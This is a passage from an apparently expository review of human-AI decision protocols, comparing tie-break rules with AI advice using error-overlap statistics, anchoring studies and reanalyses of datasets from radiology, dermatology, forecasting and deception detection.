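The right-hand side is the chance that two people who agree are right. They are both right with probability h² and both wrong with probability (1−h)², so h² is divided by the sum of the two. At h = 0.8 this is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. Letting two people overrule the AI helps as long as their shared answer is more reliable than the AI's. The protocol reaches 92.8% accuracy with an AI that is 90% accurate, but only 94.4% with one that is 95% accurate, which is slightly worse than using that AI alone.

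The protocol is more accurate than one person if the AI is better than chance, and more accurate than a three-person majority if the AI is better than one person. Strict complementarity, which means beating one person, the AI and the three-person majority, therefore requires an AI that is more accurate than one person but less accurate than two people are when they agree. That range is 80% to 94% if each person is 80% accurate, but only 60% to 69% if each is 60% accurate. On the hotel reviews, two people who agreed would be right about 52% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time, so letting them overrule it could be justified only on principle.

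### Shared errors

These formulas assume that one reader's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. In practice a blurred scan or a misleading headline can fool everyone. The usual measure of this overlap is Cohen's kappa, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied to comparing the errors of people and image-recognition networks:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

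Here "agreement" means that both readers are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement is what their accuracies would produce if they erred independently. For two readers who are each 80% accurate, that is 68% of cases. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same cases.

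Overlap in errors makes agreement less trustworthy. With a κ of 0.5 between the first person and an equally accurate AI, both are wrong on 12% of cases instead of 4%. A hospital that assumed independence would expect about 6% of the agreed answers to be wrong, but the true figure would be 14%. The protocol would also look more efficient, because more agreement means fewer tie-breaks. A hospital can't tell from a low tie-break rate alone whether both readers are accurate or tend to make the same errors.

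*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies the same mistake in a person who combines an AI's estimate with their own. A person with "correlation neglect" treats the two estimates as independent evidence and so double-counts any information they share. The second step of the tie-break protocol relies on the same assumption, because it closes a case whenever the answers match.

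Berger and colleagues study how overlap affects complementarity by modeling the first person as a leader whose answer the AI and the second person sometimes copy. The copying is only a mathematical way to set κ, since nobody in the protocol sees anyone else's answer. The table applies their formula to people who are 80% accurate. The last column gives the range of AI accuracy in which the protocol beats one person, the AI alone and a three-person majority.

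| κ between people | κ between person and AI | Accuracy with an 80% accurate AI | Human readings per case | AI accuracy needed for complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89.6% | 1.32 | 80–94% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 83.8% | 1.26 | 72–85% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 82.4% | 1.16 | 80–83% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 83.8% | 1.16 | none |

When people resemble each other more than they resemble the AI, as in the second row, the range moves down. Even an AI that is less accurate than the people can then be a better third voter than another person, because it makes different mistakes. But two people who agree are also more likely to be wrong than before, so the AI alone outperforms the protocol at a lower accuracy. In the last row, the AI makes much the same mistakes as the first person, while another person would make different ones, and complementarity disappears. The model probably makes the protocol look slightly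 too good, because it assumes that the AI's errors and the second person's are related only through the first person's. The second person probably shares the AI's errors as much as the first does.

The second row is closest to most of the data. In five of the six datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people's errors overlapped more with other people's than with the machine's. The sixth, on predicting rearrest, was a near tie. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), κ between pairs of people judging images averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. *LAION-C* (2025), which used different images, found a κ of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and vision models. The knee study also fits the second row. Its majority teams made more errors than independence predicts, but its strong radiologists disagreed with the network about as often as independent readers would. This suggests that the overlap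 was between the radiologists, with a κ of roughly 0.4.

Two AIs may also make more similar errors than a person and an AI do. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models judge 3,957 items, such as whether a model had lied or an agent's plan was unsafe. Errors correlated at 0.41 between a three-person panel and a model, and at 0.60 between the two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. The panel was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items. A second AI would therefore have been a poor substitute for the people, even though the people were slightly less accurate than either model.

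The behaviour of tie-breakers also suggests that people and the AI share errors. If their errors were independent, a second person would be equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, second people sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes in which it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those in which it was wrong. People therefore tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI, even when the first person got them right. The AI disagreed with the first person and was right in about 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13%. These figures imply that tie-breakers settled about 62% of disputes correctly, and that the AI was right in the same share. On average, adopting the AI's answer would have worked as well as asking another person.

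Forecasts with probabilities run into the same difficulty. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who doesn't know exactly how good an AI's forecasts are. If the AI's errors are unrelated or opposite to the forecaster's, giving the AI a small weight is guaranteed to help, provided that its forecasts track the truth at least to some known degree. If the errors are positively related, the guarantee holds only when

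γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise)

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors and δ the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. More overlap therefore has to be offset by a better AI or a worse forecaster, and in the second case the AI is mostly replacing the person's judgment.

Byun and Wilder measured error correlations of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on forecasts of social science experiments. The 0.96 figure probably overstates the shared blind spots, because two forecasters who answer 50% to every yes-or-no question have perfectly correlated errors even though neither has made a distinctive mistake. Telling the AI to reason against the obvious answer lowered the ForecastBench correlation to 0.50, but only one of the prompts they tried made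 a correlation negative, and only on one of the two datasets.

Guo and colleagues argue that once the errors of one person and one AI overlap enough, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can be more accurate than the better of the two. Their simple formula for how much overlap is enough applies only when both are barely better than chance, so it can't serve as a cut-off for radiologists.

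### Six datasets

The broadest test of the protocol against a human majority is the February 2026 reanalysis by Berger and colleagues. They took recorded human answers to cases with known outcomes, paired the people in every possible order, and inserted the machine's answer between the two human answers. Of the six AI systems, they built three and took three from earlier work.

| Task | Cases | People | AI | Gain over three-person majority |
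|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Neural network | 10.4 points |
| Melanoma, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Neural network | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 online participants | Neural network | 7.9 points |
| Rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 online participants | Regression on age and prior crimes | 2.3 points |
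| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 online participants | Time-series model | 10.4 points |
| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 online participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 points |

The protocol also needed between 28% and 44% fewer human readings than the majority vote. It beat majority votes of 15 people in all six datasets, which suggests that the people shared errors that more votes could not remove. The researchers chose the AI's operating threshold to maximise the protocol's accuracy on the same cases they used to test it, which could have inflated the gains. However, the gains were similar when they chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others.

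But the AI alone was more accurate than the protocol in all six datasets. The protocol departs from the AI's answer only when both people contradict it, so two people who agreed against the AI were wrong more often than right. This was true even for predicting rearrest, where the AI was a regression on two facts about the defendant and only slightly more accurate than the people.

So the reanalysis supports replacing one of three human voters with an AI, but it does not show complementarity. Only the two melanoma datasets, which together contain 200 images, involve trained specialists. Some of the AI systems are old. The version of Claude dates from June 2024, and a stronger forecaster would probably have increased both the AI's lead over the protocol and the protocol's lead over the majority vote.

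### What human approval costs

If the AI alone is more accurate, the protocol needs a justification other than accuracy. Berger and colleagues argue that people prefer to trust other people with decisions that have serious personal or ethical consequences, and that professional rules and laws such as the EU's AI Act call for accountability, which often means keeping a person involved. They also note that even advanced systems can fail in unexpected ways. Under the protocol, a person has independently reached every decision, which is arguably better than having someone sign off on an AI's recommendation.

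Letting two people outvote the AI can lead to wrong diagnoses. Two people who are each 80% accurate, and whose errors are independent, are both wrong on 4% of cases, so the protocol can't exceed 96% accuracy even with a perfect AI. If κ between them is 0.5, they are both wrong on 12% of cases and the ceiling falls to 88%. In the English study of AI as a second reader, human arbitrators similarly overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged.

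People may also add little even when a rule uses their answers selectively. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined answers from online participants with those of GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from science to spotting deception. The AI alone was 68.9% accurate and the combination 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have brought only a limited gain. However, the participants were not specialists, and many of the questions were much too hard for them.

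The argument from unexpected failures is stronger, because a test set usually leaves out the conditions under which an AI breaks down. Suppose again that people are 80% accurate and err independently. With a 95% accurate AI, the protocol is 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone and uses 1.23 human readings per case. If a new scanner then reduces the AI to guessing, the protocol is still 80% accurate, while the AI alone is 50% accurate. The tie-break rate would also jump from 23% to 50%, which somebody would probably notice. This protection is worth the lost accuracy and human effort if the AI's failures are serious and hard to foresee. But the loss of accuracy depends heavily on shared errors. With a κ of 0.5 between people and 0.2 between person and AI, the protocol would be about 86.5% accurate when the AI was working properly, a loss of 8.5 points.

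Accountability is harder to quantify, and the protocol provides less of it than the phrase "a person always approves" suggests. A hospital, for example, can name a doctor who reached the final diagnosis, but if two doctors would disagree about a case, the AI's answer determines whose diagnosis becomes final. When the AI agrees with the first doctor, nobody learns that the second would have objected.

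### From "both must say yes" to "one yes is enough"

In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) compared ways for an organisation to decide which projects to accept. In a hierarchy every evaluator has to approve a project, as under the AND rule, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough, as under the OR rule. They weighed the risk of accepting bad projects against the risk of rejecting good ones, and the benefit of more evaluations against their cost.

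The tie-break protocol can act as either one, depending on the AI's operating threshold, as Berger and colleagues point out.

In cancer screening, for example, an AI with its threshold at 1 classifies every scan as clear. If the first radiologist also judges the scan clear, the case closes. If the first radiologist disagrees with the AI and sees cancer, a second radiologist decides. The protocol is then a two-person hierarchy in which a positive result requires both radiologists to see cancer.

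With the threshold at 0, the AI calls every scan cancer, so the second radiologist decides only when the first says "no". The team therefore calls a scan cancer if either radiologist does, which makes the protocol a two-person polyarchy.

At either extreme, the AI gives the same answer for every scan, so its answer adds no information and only determines the rule for combining the two radiologists' judgments. Between the extremes, its answer also provides evidence about whether a scan shows cancer. The next table shows an invented example in which each radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, all errors are independent, and 10% of scans show cancer.

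| AI threshold | AI sensitivity / specificity | Protocol sensitivity | Protocol specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hierarchy) | 0% / 100% | 64.0% | 99.0% | 1.17 |
| High | 60% / 98% | 83.2% | 98.6% | 1.15 |
| Middle | 80% / 90% | 89.6% | 97.2% | 1.19 |
| Low | 95% / 70% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 1.33 |
| 0 (polyarchy) | 100% / 0% | 96.0% | 81.0% | 1.83 |

Moving from the hierarchy to the high threshold detects 19 more of every 100 cancers and lowers specificity by less than half a percentage point. Moving from the low threshold to the polyarchy detects fewer than two more of every 100, but lowers specificity by almost 13 points and adds half a human reading per case. Readings increase because most scans are clear, so an AI that labels every scan "cancer" disagrees with the first radiologist nearly every time. A hospital that lowers the threshold to catch more disease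 therefore needs enough second readers to settle the extra disagreements.

The real data showed the same flexibility. In each of the six datasets, Berger and colleagues found at least one threshold at which the protocol identified more true positives and raised fewer false alarms than the three-person majority. The protocol's possible trade-offs between true positives and false alarms followed the shape of the AI's ROC curve but lay below it.

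## AI advice to one person: the order of judgment and how advice is used

Advice protocols show the AI's answer to the person who makes the decision. They don't need the second person that a tie-break requires, but the result depends on how well the decision-maker uses the advice.

With AI-first advice, the person records one answer, with the AI's marks or score already on the screen. The person records two answers with human-first advice, one before the AI's answer appears and one after.

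People tend to stay close to the first answer they consider, which psychologists call anchoring. With AI-first advice, people anchor on the AI's answer, so the main danger is over-reliance, whereas the main danger with human-first advice is under-reliance because people anchor on their own answer.

The second recorded answer also makes reliance easier to measure, because researchers can count how often people switch when the AI disagrees with them. Without it, they have to estimate reliance, as Berger and colleagues did for some of their ten datasets by comparing advised people with an unadvised control group. If 40% of unadvised readers differ from the AI on a scan and 30% of advised readers do, the estimated acceptance rate is 25%. A hospital that shows the AI's advice first on every scan has no control group, so it can't tell from its records whether radiologists followed the AI or would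 have agreed with it anyway.

### When accepting advice helps

Let h be the person's accuracy alone, p the share of cases that only the AI would get right, and q the share that only the person would get right. In these disagreements, the person accepts a share a of the right advice and a share b of the wrong advice. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, then on yes-or-no questions

accuracy with advice = h + ap − bq

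The table applies this to a person who is 80% accurate and whose errors are independent of the AI's.

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy, AI 80% accurate | Accuracy, AI 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 80.0% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 86.4% | 92.1% |

In the first two rows, the person can't tell right advice from wrong. Accepting more of it makes no difference if the AI is only as accurate as the person, but raises accuracy by six points if the AI is much better. A new display can therefore improve accuracy in an experiment just by making people accept more advice. Complementarity requires the person to tell right advice from wrong, and to do so better as the AI improves. To beat the AI that is 95% accurate, this person would have to reject wrong advice at nearly five times the rate at which they reject right advice.

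### Experiments on order

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the two orders on 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI flagged any finding it scored at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own answers. A finding counted as present if at least half of an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it.

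| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings called present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the AI's threshold. Scores of 58% and 61% mean nearly the same thing, but only the second produced a flag. In the AI-first group, radiologists judged that 20% of the findings just below the threshold were present, compared with 48% of those just above it. In the human-first group, the share also rose, from 25% to 40%. Since that group hardly changed its answers after seeing the flags, most of its increase must reflect real differences between the findings. The flags therefore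 account for roughly 13 of the 28 points by which the share rose in the AI-first group.

Radiologists who had already answered made little use of the AI's advice, so it could do little good or harm. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's.

Overall accuracy does little to show which order is better, because only 91 of the 1,320 findings were present. Calling every finding absent would have been 93% accurate, better than either group. On the clear-cut findings, where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, seeing the AI's advice first helped slightly when it was right and hurt slightly when it was wrong. These differences are small for a study of 19 people, and both groups were about equally good at telling present findings from absent ones.

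*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger randomised trial, in which 70 doctors, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know the source of an answer marked it on a 19-point scale. Twenty-seven doctors consulted a language model, a customised GPT-4, from the start. The other 43 answered with ordinary reference sources, then gave their answers to the model and revised them. In both groups the model could also list where its answer and the doctor's matched and differed.

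Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's advice and 85% when they saw the advice first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Advice that came second still helped these doctors, though it had barely helped the veterinary radiologists. After the doctors who answered first saw the advice, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They may have been more willing to revise than the radiologists because the model gave reasons and commented on their answers.

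Language models can also anchor on the doctor's answer. Everett and colleagues compared the doctor's first three diagnoses with the model's supposedly independent list in 58 cases. All three appeared in the model's list in 48% of the cases where the doctor went first, but only 3% of those where the AI did. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers, but it had already received them. An AI that echoes the doctor adds little, and its agreement is weaker evidence that the doctor is right than it seems. A hospital can avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing the result after the doctor has answered.

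Two other experiments with doctors had results more favorable to human-first advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. They were most accurate when advice came after their own diagnosis and least accurate with no advice. Those who answered first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. The results were more mixed in *The Devil's Advocate*, where 30 rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, both with the AI's advice first and with their own answer first. Answering first helped on cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse on hard ones. The researchers attribute the worse performance to senior experts, who resisted AI advice that contradicted a judgment they had already made.

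People are also less likely to change their first answer if they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covers 206 trials in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. The odds that a person adopted the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right.

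These experiments probably disagree partly because the AI's lead over the people differed between them. In the language-model trial, the AI scored 12 points more than unaided doctors, so an order that made them follow it more closely was likely to help. The trial used GPT-4, and a current model would probably have a larger lead. If the AI is no better than the doctors, following it more closely doesn't help, and any improvement in discrimination from answering first matters more.

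In these studies, answering before seeing the AI's advice took only modestly longer, if at all. Both groups of veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual averages ranged from one minute to more than six, a spread that would hide a small difference. In the language-model trial, answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six doctors in the human-first group who hadn't followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, or about 15%. Answering first also records an independent judgment, which a hospital needs if it wants to measure reliance on the AI or notice changes in its doctors' own skills.

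### Added steps meant to make people think

Recording an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. Other forms show the advice only on request or make people wait for it. According to Fogliato and colleagues' review of earlier work, such steps improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but they took more time and made people less willing to work with it. Lower reliance is an improvement only if people reject mainly the wrong advice. In the table above, a person working with the better AI loses six points of accuracy if they become equally sceptical of right and wrong advice and accept 30% of it instead of 70%.

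Explanations tend to have the opposite effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced. Everyone saw a verdict from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. Some also saw a written explanation, some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, and some saw both additions.

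| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Explanations significantly improved accuracy, but people followed more of the wrong advice as well as more of the right. The difference between how often they followed right and wrong advice stayed between about 8 and 13 percentage points. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, following it more often was enough to produce more correct decisions, and accepting every verdict would have been more accurate than any of the four groups. Mishra and colleagues measure "appropriate reliance" by whether the final decision was correct, so the measure can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong.

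People followed the AI more when the two separate verdicts matched, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not they matched. This was a reasonable mistake, because in ordinary use agreement between two sources is often a sign of accuracy. Visible disagreement didn't change people's decisions, although the researchers had expected it to make them more cautious.

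Some evidence on explanations is positive. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports better performance with them, including in an experiment where radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. A radiologist can check an explanation against the image, whereas someone with ordinary experience of buying cars may be unable to judge whether an argument about a fair price is sound. Similarly, in the work that Mishra and colleagues review, whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but explanations added no further improvement.

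Showing the case for both answers is a more direct way to counter over-reliance. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people for questions on which GPT-4 was 75% accurate. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, so spending time checking can also reinforce a mistake.

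AI advice may also make people less likely to express doubt that a protocol could use. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who saw AI advice were less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them somewhat more willing to withhold judgment and to override the AI, but they still withheld judgment less readily than people without advice. If a hospital relies on unsure radiologists to ask for a colleague's opinion, showing them AI advice first could reduce these requests in cases where the AI has misled them. The veterinary radiologists who saw the AI first asked for a colleague's opinion less often when they agreed with a flag (on 1% of such findings, against 3%), but more often when they saw something the AI had not flagged.

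### What 106 experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

Results varied with the type of task and with whether the people or the AI did better alone. In decision tasks, such as diagnosis or spotting fakes, combinations did worse than the better partner by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing, they did better by 0.19, but there were far fewer of these tasks and the confidence interval included zero. Combinations beat the people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

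The formula for advice helps explain the second result. When the AI is more accurate than the person, a person who rejects right and wrong advice equally often makes the result less accurate than the AI's answers alone. A person who is more accurate than the AI also loses accuracy by accepting some advice indiscriminately. But the 0.46 suggests that these more accurate people were good enough at the task to recognise many of the AI's mistakes.

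Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, saw a similar pattern among individuals. Volunteers judged from video clips whether blood was flowing or stalled in a vessel, first alone and then with a simulated AI. Novices improved but did not reach the AI's accuracy, while the most skilled generally knew when to follow the AI and maintained or improved their accuracy. The effect of advice was least predictable for people about as accurate as the AI. The researchers also compared three AIs with the same accuracy but different balances of false alarms and misses. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could reject false alarms and did well with an AI that raised more of them but missed fewer stalls. A hospital choosing an operating threshold for AI advice should therefore consider which of the AI's errors its own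 readers can catch.

Later results mostly resemble those for a stronger AI. The doctors in the language-model trial scored no higher than the model alone, and the people judging car prices did clearly worse than their model. However, Recchia and colleagues note that the meta-analysis showed no overall effect in either direction when restricted to experiments from 2022 and 2023. They also re-examined an earlier study in which people talking to a language model did better than both the model alone and unaided people. On factual questions, people who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the team's advantage may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it will work less often as models improve.

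### Why true information can make decisions worse

Someone who used advice perfectly could never lose by seeing it, since they could always ignore it. Real people can lose even when the advice is honest and informative, because they may give it the wrong weight. Amin and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly

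They concentrate on correlation neglect, the double-counting of evidence that the person and the AI share. Suppose a doctor estimates the size of a tumour by averaging ten equally reliable clues. The AI averages five clues, four of which the doctor has already used. A doctor who weights the two averages by the number of clues behind them counts those four clues twice. If each clue has an error variance of 1, the variance of the doctor's estimate is 0.100 alone and 0.102 with the advice. Counting each of the eleven clues once would have reduced it to 0.091. The advice made the estimate slightly worse because the extra weight on the errors in the four shared clues outweighed the benefit of the new one.

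The same mistake can be more serious in a diagnosis. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms on 1% of healthy people. A positive answer from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their evidence is independent, two positive answers mean an 83% chance. But if the AI has only summarised what the doctor already knew, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who overlooks the overlap would treat it as 83%.

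The general model describes evidence by its precision, the inverse of its error variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the expected squared errors are

- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with advice: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

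The last term is the penalty for overlap. Besides augmentation and complementarity, there are two further regimes: impairment, in which advice makes the person less accurate, and automation, in which the AI alone does best. If λ is below one half, advice always helps the person. Above one half, it helps only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

The next table sets τ₀ and τ_H to 1 in the model's formulas, so the AI's precision is expressed as a multiple of the person's.

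| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with advice is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | never | up to 2.19 | above 2.19 |
| 60% | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | above 1.21 |
| 90% | below 1.00 | never | above 1.00 |

With an overlap of 60%, a weak AI does harm, a somewhat better one produces complementarity, and one that is much better than the person should work alone. At 90%, advice is never the best option, however good the AI is. With these values, complementarity disappears once the overlap exceeds 75%.

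Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mainly on the field and changes little as AI improves, because a better AI picks up familiar and unfamiliar clues in roughly constant proportions. If so, a steadily improving AI will eventually do better alone than with a person, unless people learn to use its advice better. But new sensors or kinds of data could change the overlap, and no one has yet fitted the model to measurements from real tasks. In the model, the person also knows exactly how accurate the AI is, which a radiologist using new software seldom does.

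*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) provides experimental evidence for correlation neglect. Its chest X-ray data, which *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* describes in more detail, cover 324 patients and 140 radiologists in two experimental designs. In the larger one, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases in four blocks of 15: one with both AI and the patient's clinical history, one with only AI, one with only the history, and one with neither. The order of the blocks and the choice of cases were random.

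The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but the clinical histories did. This fits the idea of overlap, since a history contains evidence that isn't in the X-ray, while the AI uses the same image the radiologist sees. But radiologists also have years of practice using histories and much less using an AI's probabilities, which could explain part of the difference.

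Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to two errors: radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and treated them as independent of their own information. The first error can partly offset the second, because a radiologist who discounts the AI's prediction also double-counts less of the evidence they share. But the radiologist then also underuses information that only the AI provides. Simply urging radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but worsen the double-counting.

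Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, or designing displays that separate new evidence from what the person already has. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless the radiologists' errors can be corrected, the best design gives most cases to a person alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a person with AI advice.

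## Choosing between advice and a tie-break

When a person and the AI agree, advice and a tie-break usually lead to the same decision. When they disagree, advice leaves the decision to the person the AI has just contradicted, while a tie-break gives it to a second person who judges the case afresh. The tie-break requires another human reading, so the choice depends mainly on how much better the second person settles disagreements than the first would after seeing the AI's answer.

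### One formula for both protocols

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues describe both protocols with the quantities from the earlier formulas: h and m are the accuracies of the person and the AI alone, and a and b are the shares of right and wrong opposing advice that the person accepts. If errors are independent and nobody drops an answer that the AI shares, then

accuracy with advice = hm + h(1−m)(1−b) + (1−h)ma

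The three terms cover cases in which both are right at first, only the person is, and only the AI is.

An independent tie-breaker is right with probability h whether or not the AI is, so they side with the AI in a share h of disputes where the AI is right and 1−h of disputes where the AI is wrong. Setting a to h and b to 1−h therefore turns the advice formula into the tie-break formula. If people are 80% accurate, a tie-break does as well as advice given to someone who, when the AI contradicts them, accepts 80% of the right advice and rejects 80% of the wrong advice.

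Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates two reasons why an advised person might fall short of that. One is a poor ability to tell right advice from wrong, and the other is a general readiness or reluctance to accept advice. The two measures are

- discrimination: d′ = z(a) − z(b)
- response bias: c = −½[z(a) + z(b)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. A positive c means that the person tends to reject advice and a negative c that they tend to accept it. Accepting 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong gives a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0.

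The next table shows how much discrimination an advised person with no bias needs to match a tie-break.

| Accuracy of people alone | d′ needed to match a tie-break |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 |
| 70% | 1.05 |
| 80% | 1.68 |
| 90% | 2.56 |

Advice has more trouble matching a tie-break when people are skilled, because skilled people also make good tie-breakers. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, readiness to accept advice can make up for weak discrimination. Someone who accepts nearly all the advice can then beat a tie-break without recognising a single error. Reluctance doesn't help in the same way when the person is more accurate than the AI. Someone who rejects all advice is only as accurate as they would be alone, which is worse than a tie-break with any AI that is better than chance. To beat the tie-break, the more accurate person needs both a sceptical bias and high discrimination.

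Reluctance to follow the AI and failure to spot its errors need different remedies. A hospital might overcome doctors' reluctance by telling them how accurate the AI is, but this would not help them see which of its answers are wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task, and divides people's losses into those from following the AI too often or too rarely and those from failing to tell cases apart.

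### Ten datasets

Berger and colleagues then compared the protocols on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. To test advice, they used the answers of people who had seen the AI's output. To test the tie-break, they paired unaided people in every possible order and used the second person's answer when the first person's differed from the AI's.

The last column of the table divides the extra human readings by the gain in accuracy. It counts advice as one reading per case.

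| Task | People | AI accuracy | Gain of tie-break over advice | Human readings per case, tie-break | Second readings per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 80 online workers | 87% | 6.7 points | 1.49 | 7 |
| Rearrest | 271 online workers | 67% | 5.8 points | 1.38 | 7 |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | 20 dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 points | 1.35 | 7 |
| Deepfake videos | 304 online participants | 78% | 4.6 points | 1.42 | 9 |
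| Skin cancer, 196 images | 109 dermatologists | 80% | 3.3 points | 1.33 | 10 |
| News headlines | 241 members of the public | 52% | 3.0 points | 1.48 | 16 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 10 endoscopists | 79% | 2.2 points | 1.20 | 9 |
| Tone of book reviews | 91 online workers | 84% | 2.2 points | 1.22 | 10 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 11 endoscopists | 79% | 1.1 points | 1.25 | 22 |
| Tone of beer reviews | 92 online workers | 84% | 0.3 points | 1.30 | 111 |

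The tie-break was more accurate than advice in every dataset, and by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). But the interval for the gain included zero in four datasets: the beer reviews, the headlines, the non-expert endoscopists and the smaller skin cancer set. On average, the tie-break needed about eight second readings for each additional right answer.

Revising an answer after seeing advice usually takes much less work than a fresh reading. The usual count treats each as one reading, so advice that comes after a first answer uses two readings per case. This makes the tie-break appear to take less effort and overstates any advantage it has.

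The tie-break found more of the true positives in all ten datasets, but correctly cleared more of the negatives in only five. That pattern would be more useful to a screening programme trying to reduce missed cancers than to one trying to reduce false alarms.

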